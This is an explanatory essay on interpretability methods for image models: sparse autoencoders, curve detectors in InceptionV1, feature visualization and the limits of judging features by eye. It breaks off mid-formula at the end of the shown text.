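# Checking interpretations of image models by eye: why it helps and how it misleads

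## What a picture is supposed to show about a model's insides

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. In an image model, the input is a grid of pixel values. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, and the last layer produces a label, a caption or another image. Engineers design the layers and the training procedure, but training sets the network's millions of weights, so nobody can look up what a given number in the middle layers stands for. Researchers propose an answer, such as "this one detects wheels", and very often check it by eye. They produce a picture associated with that number and look for wheels in it.

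### Units, activations and directions

A unit is one neuron of a network or, in a convolutional network, one channel, meaning a small filter that the network applies at every position of the image. A unit's activation is a number computed from the input. Much of the early work on units used InceptionV1, a Google image classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a family of units in an early layer of InceptionV1 called curve detectors. Each has a high activation when the image contains a curved line or boundary with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each responds most strongly to a different orientation, and together they cover all orientations.

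A layer with n units gives n activations, which can be treated as a point in an n-dimensional space, the layer's activation space, with one axis per unit. These axes are not necessarily the most informative directions in the space. A weighted sum of activations, such as 0.6 times one plus 0.8 times another, also corresponds to a direction and gives one number per image. A feature is a direction that some method has found and that researchers propose as one thing the model represents. The working assumption behind the search for features is the linear representation hypothesis, that networks encode concepts as directions and add those directions together when several concepts are present. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), the weak version of the hypothesis (some concepts work this way) has decent support, while the strong version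 (all of them do) is false for some models.

A method produces only a direction. A person or a language model then looks at some evidence, usually pictures, and describes the feature in human terms, such as "striped fur". The word "concept" is best kept for that description, though the literature uses it loosely. For example, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) uses "features", "concepts", "neurons" and "codes" for the same objects.

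### One unit, unrelated subjects

We would have little need for other directions if every unit had one describable job, but many don't. Unit 55 in InceptionV1's layer 4e, for example, activates strongly for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images optimised to excite the unit contain recognisable whiskers and cat's eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, so Olah and colleagues reject the idea that it responds to some shared property, such as a pair of round shiny things side by side. A unit like this, which responds to several unrelated concepts, is called polysemantic, while a unit that responds to only one is called monosemantic.

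The usual explanation for units that respond to unrelated things is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several of them. In InceptionV1, for example, a unit in layer mixed4c detects cars, with wheels at the bottom of its field and windows at the top. The next layer spreads the car information over several units that mostly detect dogs, rather than keeping it in a single unit. This causes little interference as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together, because a later layer can still distinguish them. Geometry also helps, because a space with n dimensions can hold exponentially many directions that are almost at right angles to one another, though only n that are exactly so.

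### The sparse autoencoder

If features lie in superposition, inspecting units one by one will keep turning up mixtures of features. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is currently the most popular tool for separating these mixtures. Researchers train this small network on the activations of a model whose weights they keep fixed. It rewrites each activation vector e as a sum of a few directions from a long list, called the dictionary.

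The encoder comes first:

z = σ(W_enc(e − b) + b_enc)

The vector b is a learned offset, typically close to an average activation, and subtracting it leaves what is particular to this image. Each row of the matrix W_enc belongs to one dictionary feature, and multiplying by the row measures how well the activation matches that feature. The term b_enc shifts each result up or down, which works as a threshold. In the simplest version, σ is ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. The result z holds one strength per feature, and most of them are zero.

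The decoder rebuilds the activation from the strengths:

ê = W_dec z + b

Each column of the decoder matrix W_dec is one feature's direction in activation space. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's strength, sums the results and adds the offset back.

Training adjusts both matrices to make ê close to e while keeping z sparse. A common method minimises ‖e − ê‖² + λ‖z‖₁, the squared reconstruction error plus the sum of the strengths weighted by λ. Another keeps only the K largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) sets K to 20. The dictionary normally has many more features than the activation vector has dimensions. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) uses 24,576 features, 32 for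 every dimension of the layer.

In a toy example with two units and three features, the directions are (1, 1) for "cat face", (1, −1) for "car front" and (−1, 0) for "grass". The directions have unequal lengths only to keep the numbers simple. Both offsets are zero, and activations may be negative. Suitable encoder rows are (0.5, 0.5), (0.5, −0.5) and (−1, 0).

| The image contains | e | W_enc e | z after ReLU | ê |
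|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat face at strength 2 | (2, 2) | (2, 0, −2) | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 2) |
| car front at strength 2 | (2, −2) | (0, 2, −2) | (0, 2, 0) | (2, −2) |
| cat face at 2 and grass at 1 | (1, 2) | (1.5, −0.5, −1) | (1.5, 0, 0) | (1.5, 1.5) |

The first unit has the value 2 for both the cat and the car. Sorting photographs by that unit would therefore mix cats with cars, while sorting by the first entry of z separates them.

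The example also shows why reconstruction alone is not enough. With three directions in a plane, many codes rebuild the same activation. For the cat image, z = (3, 1, 2) and z = (2, 0, 0) both give exactly (2, 2). The sparsity penalty favors the second code because its strengths sum to 2 rather than 6. In the last row of the table, the exact code would be (2, 0, 1), but this encoder misses the grass and understates the cat. Real SAEs make such errors too, so Stevens and colleagues add the missing part back whenever they edit an activation, so that the edit changes only the feature they mean to change.

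The training objective never refers to anything a person would recognise. The example came with labels such as "cat face", but a real SAE produces thousands of unnamed directions, and somebody has to work out what, if anything, each one stands for.

### Three kinds of picture

A feature visualization is a synthetic image made by adjusting pixels step by step until a chosen unit or feature activates strongly. Top-activating images are the dataset images on which the unit or feature activates most strongly, often with the responsible region highlighted.

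Images generated under steering are pictures that a model produces after researchers turn one of its internal features up or down. Some of this work uses models that already generate images, such as the diffusion models in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025). In *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), Gu, Beattie and colleagues instead alter the activations of a model that only analyses images, then use a separate decoder to convert the altered activations back into pixels.

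### Four claims a viewer may draw

Someone who looks at a row of top-activating photographs, all of them showing striped fur, can come away believing quite different things. In rising strength they are:

1. The unit responds to X.
2. The unit responds only to X.
3. The model uses the unit for X.
4. X is one of the model's own separate components.

The same claims can be made about SAE features. Each claim is harder to establish than the one before it, but a later claim can be true when an earlier one is false. For example, InceptionV1 evidently carries car information in units that mostly detect dogs, so a model can use a unit for X (claim 3) even when the unit also responds to other things and claim 2 is false. Sharkey and colleagues complain that researchers in the field have commonly treated hypotheses about components as conclusions, which is easy to do by taking evidence for one of these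 claims as evidence for another.

Even claim 1 needs more than the row of photographs, because the photographs can share several properties at once. Gu and colleagues show pairs of SAE features that fire on nearly identical images and regions, although one tracks the presence of a pattern and the other its density. For another feature, found in images of birds, the top images suggested pale tail feathers but fit a tail pose or a bird in flight equally well. Turning the feature up in the model and decoding the result made the tail whiter, which favours colour. The highlighted region can also mislead. A vision transformer, the type of network in most current work, cuts the image into patches and mixes information between them, so a patch can light up because of something elsewhere in the image. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe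 a "roaring face" feature that depends on eyes and nose occurring together, although the activation map alone would have suggested an open mouth.

Testing claim 1 therefore requires images in which X changes but the things that usually appear with it do not. To test curve detectors, Olah and colleagues drew artificial curves with varying orientation, curvature and background, and the units fired only near the expected orientation. They also count feature visualization as causal evidence, arguing that everything in the optimised image is there because it raised the activation.

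Claim 2 is about absence, so it can be no more reliable than the search behind it. The highest-ranked images in one dataset are a small sample from the top of the activation range. Stevens and colleagues looked for a "Brazil" feature in CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions, and in DINOv2, which Meta trained on images alone. The CLIP feature fired on Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, and did not fire on Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. In DINOv2 they found a feature that also fired on their Brazilian pictures, but its top-activating images in ImageNet were of lamps. A viewer who had checked only the Brazilian pictures would have judged the two models equal in this respect.

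So claim 2 has to be tested on near misses, like the Argentinian flag, on several datasets, and on images from the middle of the activation range. The middle range matters because a second subject may activate the unit too weakly to reach the top row. Olah and colleagues checked moderate activations for the curve detectors and found mostly imperfect or slightly rotated curves, but still would not rule out some rare other stimulus. It seems about right for a claim of this kind to say only that other causes are rare or weak, as far as anyone has looked.

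A unit could pass both tests and make no difference to anything the model does. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that top-activating images, however coherent they look, may not establish any causal influence on the model's behaviour. Testing Claim 3 therefore requires an intervention. Stevens and colleagues started with a photograph that a classifier, using CLIP's activations, labelled as a blue jay. When they suppressed a feature whose example images showed blue feathers, the prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. In a scene-labelling task, they suppressed a "sand" feature everywhere in the image. The labels for the sandy patches changed to "earth, ground" and "water", while those for other patches hardly changed.

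These cases are persuasive, but they are individual images chosen through manual exploration, so they show that such features can steer an output but not how often they do. A changed label also cannot identify X by itself because, as Gu and colleagues point out, knowing that a feature changes the category does not tell us which visual property it carries. Claim 3 needs the evidence for claim 1 as well as the intervention, and preferably a comparison with edits of the same size along other directions. For the curve detectors, the weights provide a different kind of support, since the units that take input from these detectors detect circles, spirals and other shapes that involve curves.

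Claim 4 says that the model itself is built out of parts like X, and that the method found X rather than invented it. Pictures support this claim least well. Sharkey and colleagues note that top-activating examples often suggest a plausible explanation even for a direction picked arbitrarily, so a coherent row of images cannot show that the direction was special. With SAEs, researchers also choose the length of the dictionary, and in the limit a long and sparse enough one would assign a feature to each data point. The features also depend on the data used to train the SAE. In language models, SAEs trained on general text mostly lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat conversations had one. If a component belongs to the model, its presence should not depend on which text was used to train a second network.

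Chiaburu and colleagues list three design goals for an SAE: more features than dimensions, directions nearly at right angles, and only a few features active at once. They argue that these are at most necessary conditions, since none of them ensures that the directions correspond to anything a person would call a concept.

Better evidence for claim 4 would be a feature that reappears when other researchers train other dictionaries on other data, and that predicts the model's behaviour better than arbitrary directions do. Olah and colleagues went further with curve detectors. They set the weights of a replacement by hand, based on their account of how the units work, and it behaved much like the original. Few features have been studied this closely. A more general approach is to test the method on networks whose components are already known, for example because someone compiled a simple program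 into the weights.

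## Why researchers chose image models as test beds

Much of the early work on explaining single units used image classifiers, and people still go back to them to try out new methods, even though the definitions of a unit, a feature and an SAE also apply to language models. Researchers can rank sentences by how strongly they activate a unit, just as they rank photographs.

Dumitru Erhan and colleagues described the basic technique of feature visualization in 2009. Alexander Mordvintsev, Christopher Olah and Mike Tyka made it widely known in 2015 with a Google blog post on "inceptionism", in which they started from random noise and adjusted the image until a classifier responded strongly to it. In 2017 Olah, Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert published "Feature Visualization", which treats the technique as a tool for studying the inside of a network, and later work on InceptionV1 follows their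 procedure. "Zoom In", from 2020, is part of the Circuits thread, a series of articles that aimed to reverse-engineer InceptionV1. By then researchers treated an optimised image as one piece of evidence for a claim about what a unit detects, alongside photographs, artificial stimuli and the network's weights, rather than as the result itself.

Researchers have stated some of their reasons for preferring images in print. Others are a reconstruction from what they did.

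### Four reasons and their limits

Feature visualization requires knowing how to change each pixel to raise a chosen unit's activation. Calculus can provide this because a pixel's brightness can change by as little as a hundredth, and the network's activations change slightly with it. Text does not allow this because a language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and no token lies one per cent of the way from "cat" to "dog". Researchers can apply the same calculus to the vectors that represent tokens inside the model, but the resulting vector usually matches no token. *Prisma* (2025), which presents an open-source toolkit for interpreting vision models, contrasts discrete text with continuous images to describe how the two fields differ. The idea that this difference gave researchers a reason to choose images is an inference from that contrast.

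Continuous pixel values are a good reason to choose image models for feature visualization, which uses gradients to optimise an image, but they don't matter for collecting top-activating examples, which needs no gradient. Continuity also has a drawback. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) varied the curvature and orientation of drawn curves and found that some barely perceptible changes moved a unit's activation by several standard deviations. They suspected that subtle changes could have even larger effects in the full space of pixels, where far more than two properties can vary. An optimiser that can alter every pixel could exploit such changes.

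People can also take in a picture at a glance, whereas they have to read a page of text excerpts. This reason is mostly inferred, though some contributors to interpretability forums have remarked that images seem easy because humans are so good at interpreting them. But the first interpretation that comes to mind may not be the only possible one. Joseph and Nanda (2024), in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, point out that a yellow patch on a goldfinch might stand for yellow, a wing, a goldfinch, a bird or an animal. Careful looking also takes time. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand according to whether they contained a curve, and he eventually began to see afterimages and could not tell whether the faint curves were really there.

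If a model generates images, a researcher can change one feature and see all the consequences together, including those that nobody thought to measure. Gytis Daujotas did this by altering features of CLIP and rendering the results with image generators. This advantage cannot explain the early preference for image models, because InceptionV1 outputs only scores for labels. Joseph and Nanda also began with models that analyse images rather than generate them. They explained that vision transformers have nearly the same architecture as language transformers, so many existing techniques carry over. They expected diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise over many steps, to require a larger conceptual leap.

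The best-documented reason is that the early layers of a vision network contain features people already understood. Most units in InceptionV1's first layer are either colour-contrast detectors or Gabor filters, which respond to an edge or stripe of a certain width and orientation. Neuroscientists had found cells with similar preferences in the visual cortex of animals, and engineers had long used the same filters in image processing. Cammarata and colleagues say they chose curve detectors partly because a curve is only slightly more complex than what a Gabor filter detects. They add that artificial curves are easy to generate, and that the units are close enough to the pixels for someone to trace every connection back to the input. Researchers also borrowed methods from neuroscience. *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, another article on InceptionV1, describes the tuning curve, a plot of how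 a neuron's response changes with one property of the stimulus, as standard practice in that field.

This advantage shrinks in deeper layers. In layer mixed4a, one layer after the main curve detectors, unit 406 at first looks like a detector for upward-facing curves with odd responses at two other angles. Photographs suggest it detects the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant. Cammarata and colleagues concede that whether to call this a curve or an object is a judgement call, and neuroscientists have no agreed answer to check it against.

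### Ten units that detect curves

In 2020 researchers disagreed about whether units track properties that a person could put into words. Cammarata and colleagues wanted one case strong enough to persuade a sceptic, or at least to make the sceptic say exactly where the argument fails. They studied ten units in layer mixed3b and broke the claim "these units detect curves" into parts. Curves must cause the activation, rather than something that tends to accompany them. The units must respond to many kinds of curve and have no important second function, and the ten together must cover all orientations.

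The researchers did their most laborious work on unit 379. Images optimised to activate the unit showed curves every time, even when the researchers also rewarded the optimiser for making the images differ from one another. This is evidence against a second subject that activates the unit about as strongly as curves do, but not against one that activates it weakly.

Photographs can cover the rest of the range, but they bring a different risk. Many of the images that activated unit 379 most strongly were clocks, so someone who looked only at those images might have called it a clock detector. The researchers therefore sampled images from every level of activation, and Cammarata labelled them without seeing the activations. He used four categories: a curve in the unit's preferred orientation, an imperfect curve, no curve, and a curve turned more than 45 degrees away. The labels separated cleanly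 by activation level.

Even so, most of what the unit does involves no clear curve. It is active in about 11 per cent of cases, usually only slightly, and strong activations are so rare that they disappear on an ordinary plot of frequencies. Whether this matters depends on how one weighs rare strong responses against common weak ones. Cammarata and colleagues multiplied each activation level a by its probability p(a), since the unit's average output is the sum

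E[a] = Σ a · p(a)

and each term is what that level contributes. Measured this way, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the unit's output. The researchers put the rest down to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the unit misfire.

To support this, they looked at where the activation came from. Before the threshold is applied, a unit's value is a constant plus the contributions of units in the previous layer, each equal to that unit's activation times the connecting weight. Rendering these contributions as an image revealed faint curves in many photographs that Cammarata had labelled as having none. This is the weakest part of their evidence, because the weights of a curve detector favour pieces of a curve. A picture of activation times weight may therefore look like pieces of a curve even when the photograph contains nothing a person would call a curve.

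Drawn stimuli avoid this difficulty, because whoever draws the curve sets its orientation and radius. Simple line drawings raised activations to as much as 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs, and colour or filling made little difference. To test similar shapes, the researchers also drew angles, which excited a unit most when they resembled its preferred curve. The strongest activation rose each time the researchers rounded the corner further. If the units responded to any shape with the right orientation, rounding should not have mattered.

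*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) also reports evidence from replacing the learned curve detectors with a copy whose weights were set by hand, based on an account of how lines and edges combine into curve detectors. The copy matched the learned units fairly well across a range of radii and orientations but handled colours and textures less well, so the account explains the units' response to shape better than their indifference to everything else.

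Together, these lines of evidence are a stronger check than looking alone because they fail in different ways. Optimised images can be unrepresentative, photographs contain incidental objects such as clock faces, and drawings may leave out whatever else the unit responds to. A hand-built network could behave like the original for other reasons. A mistaken interpretation would have to pass all of these checks. Cammarata and colleagues expected the work to take a week, but it took months. They write that they understood the basics of the curve detectors at first glance, and their later work confirmed this. However, one carefully chosen family of units is not enough to establish how often first impressions are right.

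### SAEs return to InceptionV1

Researchers have since turned mainly to language models. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes significant progress on these models and a substantial gap for models that combine images and text. Most of the tools that *Prisma* lists are also for language models, including TransformerLens, which is used to analyse circuits, and Gemma Scope, a collection of ready-made SAEs.

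Researchers developed SAEs largely on language models, but SAEs then gave them a reason to return to image models. Polysemantic units had been a major obstacle for the Circuits thread, and Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, saw SAEs as a chance to resume the original project. Gorton explicitly chose to study curve detectors, which were probably the best-characterised units in the network and so a natural target for finding out how an SAE behaves.

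Gorton trained SAEs on five early layers. In mixed3b, the SAE covered only the branch with 5 × 5 filters, where earlier work had found the curve detectors concentrated, and its dictionary had eight features for every unit. The new features can be meaningfully compared with the units from earlier work only if the network is the same, so Gorton also checked the Lucent library's copy against the original. A slight difference in one normalisation layer changed the model's behaviour significantly, and Gorton corrected it.

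The main test reused the synthetic curves from 2020. Some SAE features closely matched known curve detectors, while others responded to orientations that no single unit covered. Cammarata and colleagues had already reported such gaps, two large and some smaller, and explained them partly by "double curve" units, which respond to curves in two very different orientations.

Gorton decomposed one of these double units, unit 359, mainly into three SAE features. Two of them each responded to one of the curves, and the third still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with a stronger sparsity penalty. As the penalty rose, the double feature's maximum activation fell and those of the two single-curve features grew. This is consistent with Gorton's suspicion, but the researcher chooses the penalty, and it favours describing a curve with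 one well-aligned direction over two partial ones. The trend alone therefore can't show whether the network ever represents the two curves as one thing.

The gap-filling result is stronger evidence than a row of images of curved objects would have been. The drawn curves, the way of measuring responses and the positions of the gaps all existed before anyone trained the SAE, so Gorton could not adjust them to suit the features. Gorton also sampled photographs from ten levels of activation, because top examples can mislead. But nobody knew how many curve detectors the network should have, so filling a gap does not amount to recovering a known component. Gorton also reports no comparison with arbitrary directions, and a mixture of two neighbouring curve units might also respond to orientations between them.

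Gorton calls the work a very early report and does not systematically defend how typical its examples are. Later experiments also weakened the case for training on a single branch. In an SAE trained on all of mixed3b, even the feature most concentrated in the 5 × 5 branch had only about 80 per cent of its positive weight there, and some features had almost none. Gorton still considers the earlier features valid, but an SAE trained on one branch will miss features that spread across several.

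*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports examples of superposition across layers and calls for automated methods to map the whole network. *Prisma* includes more than 80 sparse autoencoders for vision models, so researchers don't have to train their own.

### A dispute about what images can teach

In March 2024, a few months before Gorton's paper, Joseph and Nanda published a post introducing an early version of the Prisma library. They argued that interpretability had to keep pace with models that handle images as well as text. The comments include an unusually direct discussion of whether image models make good test beds.

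One commenter accepted work on images as a reasonable way to diversify research, but objected to calling it crucial when mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model through its internal parts, had not yet done anything useful in any domain. The commenter compared this to fusion power, where many countries will eventually need plants, but the obstacle today is getting fusion to work at all, and building in a second country would not remove it. The commenter also saw little reason to expect that methods that solved the problem for language would fail for images.

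Another commenter argued for images on different grounds: some insights may apply to every kind of model but be easier to discover in one kind. One reason is that image models are smaller. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, does many impressive things with far fewer parameters than a comparable language model, and the autoencoder inside it, which compresses images and restores them, is smaller still. Smaller size makes a whole model easier to study, but the work is still hard, given that ten units of InceptionV1 took months.

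The same commenter noted that some image models have a known best output. An autoencoder should return the image it received. A network trained to represent a three-dimensional scene should match the computer model used to render its training images, and a researcher can check it at any point. With language, nobody knows the ideal probability for each possible next word, so researchers can say only that a change looks sensible. Knowing the best output helps researchers measure errors in the output, but this advantage does not extend to internal features, because two autoencoders could return the same perfect image and represent it quite differently internally.

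The commenter also expected models to use many categories for which people have no word. Researchers studying language models tend to pick a concept that already has a name and look for the part that computes it. The commenter thought that working with images would force researchers to face the unnamed categories, since viewers recognise far more structure in a picture than they can name. If so, the ease of judging pictures at a glance becomes a hazard, because a viewer who lacks the right word will probably use the nearest familiar one. This problem did not arise with curve detectors, because everyone already has a word for a curve.

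Joseph agreed and suggested that language may be the special case. People have already divided the world into words, whereas a model such as DINO, trained without captions, may divide it in ways that are harder to interpret. Joseph called these ideas intuitions that still needed to be formalised. In a later post, *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities for multimodal interpretability*, Joseph was still sceptical of putting language models ahead of other kinds.

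The two sides are partly compatible. One questions the urgency of work on image models, while the other's case requires only that some of what researchers learn on images transfers to language models. Some research has already carried over between the two kinds of model. The Circuits thread found polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated features, in an image classifier. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders to address the same problem in language models, and Gorton then applied them to the original classifier. But Joseph and Nanda note that some techniques that depend on the direction of information flow fail to transfer, because each patch in a standard vision transformer can draw on every other, while a language model's tokens draw only on earlier ones.

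A later comment in the thread proposed, as a standard for the whole field, that a useful method should be able to do some specific thing better than existing methods, at least in a test bed. For claims about internal features, that comparison requires cases where someone has planted or annotated the right answer. Using a small model or knowing the model's output doesn't provide that answer.

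## How an optimised picture of a unit is made, and what the method adds

Feature visualizations are made by activation maximisation, in which a program adjusts an image while the network's weights stay fixed. The program starts from random noise and computes the gradient of the chosen unit's activation, which gives, for each pixel, how much the activation would change if that pixel's value rose slightly. It moves all the pixels a small step in the direction of the gradient, then repeats the process hundreds or thousands of times, computing a new gradient for each new image.

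Most versions also discourage unnatural images. The simplest way is to subtract a penalty R(x), which is large for images that look unnatural, multiplied by a number λ that sets its weight. The program then maximises f(x) − λR(x), and each step is

x ← x + η(∇f(x) − λ∇R(x))

where ∇ stands for the gradient and η for the step size. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives this rule without the penalty and points out that it can be expected to find only a local maximum. The function f can have many peaks, and the program climbs one near its starting point, so different noise can lead to a different picture.

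Researchers also have to choose f. For a channel, f can be the response at one position or over the whole image. For an output class, it can be the class's raw score or the probability computed from all the scores. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, got better-looking pictures from the raw score. The usual explanation is that optimisation can raise the probability of "dog" by lowering the scores for other classes, without making the image more dog-like.

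### Why unrestricted optimisation gives noise

With no penalty, the optimised image is usually made of speckles and fine repeating patterns that activate the unit strongly but mean nothing to a viewer. This is partly because images contain so many values, about 150,000 in a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. Suppose a unit multiplies each value by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results. Changing every value by only 0.01, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the activation by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 15, and the change looks like faint noise. Real units are more complicated, but the program can still raise their activation by combining many tiny changes to the image.

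Another part of the noise seems to come from the network's architecture. Layers that skip positions or merge neighbouring ones produce checkerboard patterns in the gradient, and each optimisation step adds these patterns to the image. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert suggest this is an important cause, though they do not claim to understand the noise fully. They add that if the program runs long enough, something the unit really detects tends to appear, but the noise dominates it.

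The noisy images do activate the unit, so they are not mistakes. They resemble adversarial examples, which are images with small, deliberate changes that make a network misclassify them. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports the same resemblance when a program optimises an image towards a direction in activation space instead of a single unit. The program searches all possible images for ones that activate the unit, whereas researchers usually want to know which of the images the network is likely to receive would do so. To find those, they have to add information about what images normally look like, which is called the prior.

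### Two numbers and a penalty

A very small example shows what the added information does to the picture. Suppose an image has only two adjustable numbers: x₁, the strength of a broad, smooth pattern, and x₂, the strength of a fine one. The unit's activation is 3x₁ + 4x₂, so it responds a little more to the fine pattern. Without a penalty, both numbers would grow for ever. With a penalty in which k sets the extra cost of fine detail, the program maximises

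3x₁ + 4x₂ − ½(x₁² + k·x₂²)

Both slopes are zero at the maximum, so 3 − x₁ = 0 and 4 − k·x₂ = 0. The maximum is therefore at (3, 4/k), which is (3, 4) when k = 1 and (3, 0.5) when k = 8.

The prior determines which part of the unit's preference the viewer sees. The unit has not changed and still gives the fine pattern more weight than the broad one. But the second picture contains six times as much of the broad pattern as of the fine one, so a viewer would probably say that the unit detects smooth shapes. The activation at the optimum has also fallen from 25 to 11, which nobody can tell from the picture alone.

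Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the same thing in terms of probability. Maximising f(x) − λR(x) means finding the most probable image under a distribution proportional to

exp(f(x)) · exp(−λR(x))

The second factor acts as an assumption about how common each image is, whether or not the researchers intended this. In the example, setting k = 8 means assuming that the strength of fine patterns varies only about a third as much as that of broad ones, since 1/√8 is about 0.35. Zhou and colleagues conclude that an optimised picture reflects both the meaning of the feature and which images the penalty penalises least.

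### Hand-made remedies

The example uses a simple smoothness penalty. A common version, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Blurring the image slightly at every step has a similar effect. Both methods suppress noise, but they also discourage edges, because an edge is a sharp difference between neighbouring pixels. Some researchers blur with a bilateral filter, which helps a little because it smooths within regions and preserves the boundaries between them.

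A different remedy is to transform the image at random before each step, so that the program maximises the average activation over many slightly different versions. A shift of a few pixels can spoil a noise pattern that works only when it lines up exactly with the network's grid of filters, but it leaves a wheel recognisable. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5 per cent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and then shifted it again by up to 8 pixels, at each of 2,560 steps. Their recipe is still used, for example in *Probing the Probes*. It too makes an assumption, that small shifts and rotations should not matter. If a unit is sensitive to them, as the curve detectors were to some barely perceptible changes, the averaging may hide this.

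With the Fourier parameterisation, the program adjusts waves instead of pixels. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad ones that span the whole picture to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. The program rescales these waves so that all frequencies have equal energy, and it replaces red, green and blue with colour coordinates that are uncorrelated in photographs. These changes leave the peaks of f where they were but alter the path the program takes to them. In the two-number example with k = 1, we could write x₂ as z/4 and adjust z. Starting from zero with a step size of 0.1, the first step then leads to (0.3, 0.025) instead of (0.3, 0.4), although the optimum is still (3, 4). A program that stops early will therefore produce a smoother picture.

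Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert could not tell whether optimising in Fourier space only speeds up gradient ascent or also leads to different peaks. Ordinary ascent kept improving as they ran it exponentially longer, so it had not reached a peak they could compare. Stopping early can act like a prior even when the objective has no penalty term, so the distinction matters less to a viewer than it might seem.

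These remedies work less well on newer networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, made Fourier pictures for all 1,000 output classes of a vision transformer. On average, the pictures had much more high-frequency energy than ImageNet photographs. Each wave in a Fourier picture has a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (how far it is shifted). People recognise objects mainly by phase, since the phases determine where the waves line up to form edges. The paper's method, MACO, so fixes every magnitude at its average over a set of natural images and lets the program change only the phases. It needs just two random transformations, cropping and added noise.

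Fel and colleagues then gave 500 of the pictures to six other classifiers. Of the pictures made for one vision transformer, a small ConvNeXt network assigned 96 per cent of the MACO ones to the intended class, compared with 52 per cent of the Fourier ones. So the pictures contain something that other networks also associate with the class, rather than noise that works on only one network. However, fixing the magnitudes determines in advance how much fine detail a picture will have, which is where the unit and the prior conflicted in the small example. Fel and colleagues concede that an informative picture, including one that exposes a spurious feature, may have to depart from the spectrum of natural images.

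### Learning the prior from real images

A stronger remedy is to let a second network define what a natural image is. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, took a generator G that two of them, Dosovitskiy and Thomas Brox, had already trained to turn the activations of one layer of CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier, back into images. Its training rewarded images that resembled the original, produced similar activations and fooled a further network whose task was to spot synthetic images. To visualize a unit h, the program leaves the pixels alone and searches for a code y, the generator's input, that maximises

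h(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

with λ = 0.005. The gradient passes from the unit back through the image and the generator to the code. The program also keeps each number in the code within the range that real images produce. It can therefore reach only images that the generator can draw, and most of these look fairly natural.

The pictures were far more realistic than earlier ones. To find out where the realism came from, Nguyen and colleagues trained three new networks, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 altered copies. They made the altered copies by cutting each image into quarters and shuffling them for the first network, swapping the colour channels for the second, and blurring the images for the third. With the generator unchanged, the units for altered classes gave pictures with cut-up objects, wrong colours or washed-out details, while those for ordinary classes often gave coherent, natural-looking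 pictures.

This is good evidence that the generator does not simply override the unit, and the researchers knew what the pictures should show because they had made the alterations themselves. But the alterations were crude and affected every image in a class. A generator could reproduce such alterations and still add a plausible background or fill in a missing leg. Picture quality also fell when the network being studied differed more from CaffeNet, so a poor picture may mean only that the unit and generator are badly matched.

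Researchers also influence the pictures by choosing settings according to how the results look. Nguyen and colleagues tried random settings for λ, the step size and the number of steps, and kept those that gave the best images. They also found no correlation between how strongly a picture activated a unit and how recognisable it was. An essay on the Explainable Intelligent Systems website, also called *Feature Visualization*, says that researchers in the field generally adjust the procedure until the pictures look right, without registering beforehand which procedure they will use. If pictures of wheels count as a success and pictures of unfamiliar textures as a failure, the published method will favour things that people can name.

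Methods from 2025 and 2026 tie the picture to real images in other ways. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts the picture until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of a set of reference images, rather than maximising the unit's activation. This prevents repeated patterns, because a picture with twenty dog noses would produce far more high activations than a photograph of a dog. CLIP recognised the class in 67 per cent of the VITAL pictures made from ResNet50, a common classifier, compared with 69 per cent of real photographs and 13 per cent of MACO pictures.

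For an output class, the references are random images of that class. For a unit inside the network, they are the image patches that activate it most, so VITAL pictures can show whatever those patches have in common. A picture of unit 379 of InceptionV1, the curve detector whose top images included many clocks, could therefore show clock faces. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge this problem, giving the example of grass in pictures of birds. They reduce it by weighting every activation by its estimated contribution to the unit, so how far the picture can be trusted depends on how accurate those estimates are.

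Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model as the prior and draw samples instead of looking for a single best image. Their target distribution is

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β·s(x))

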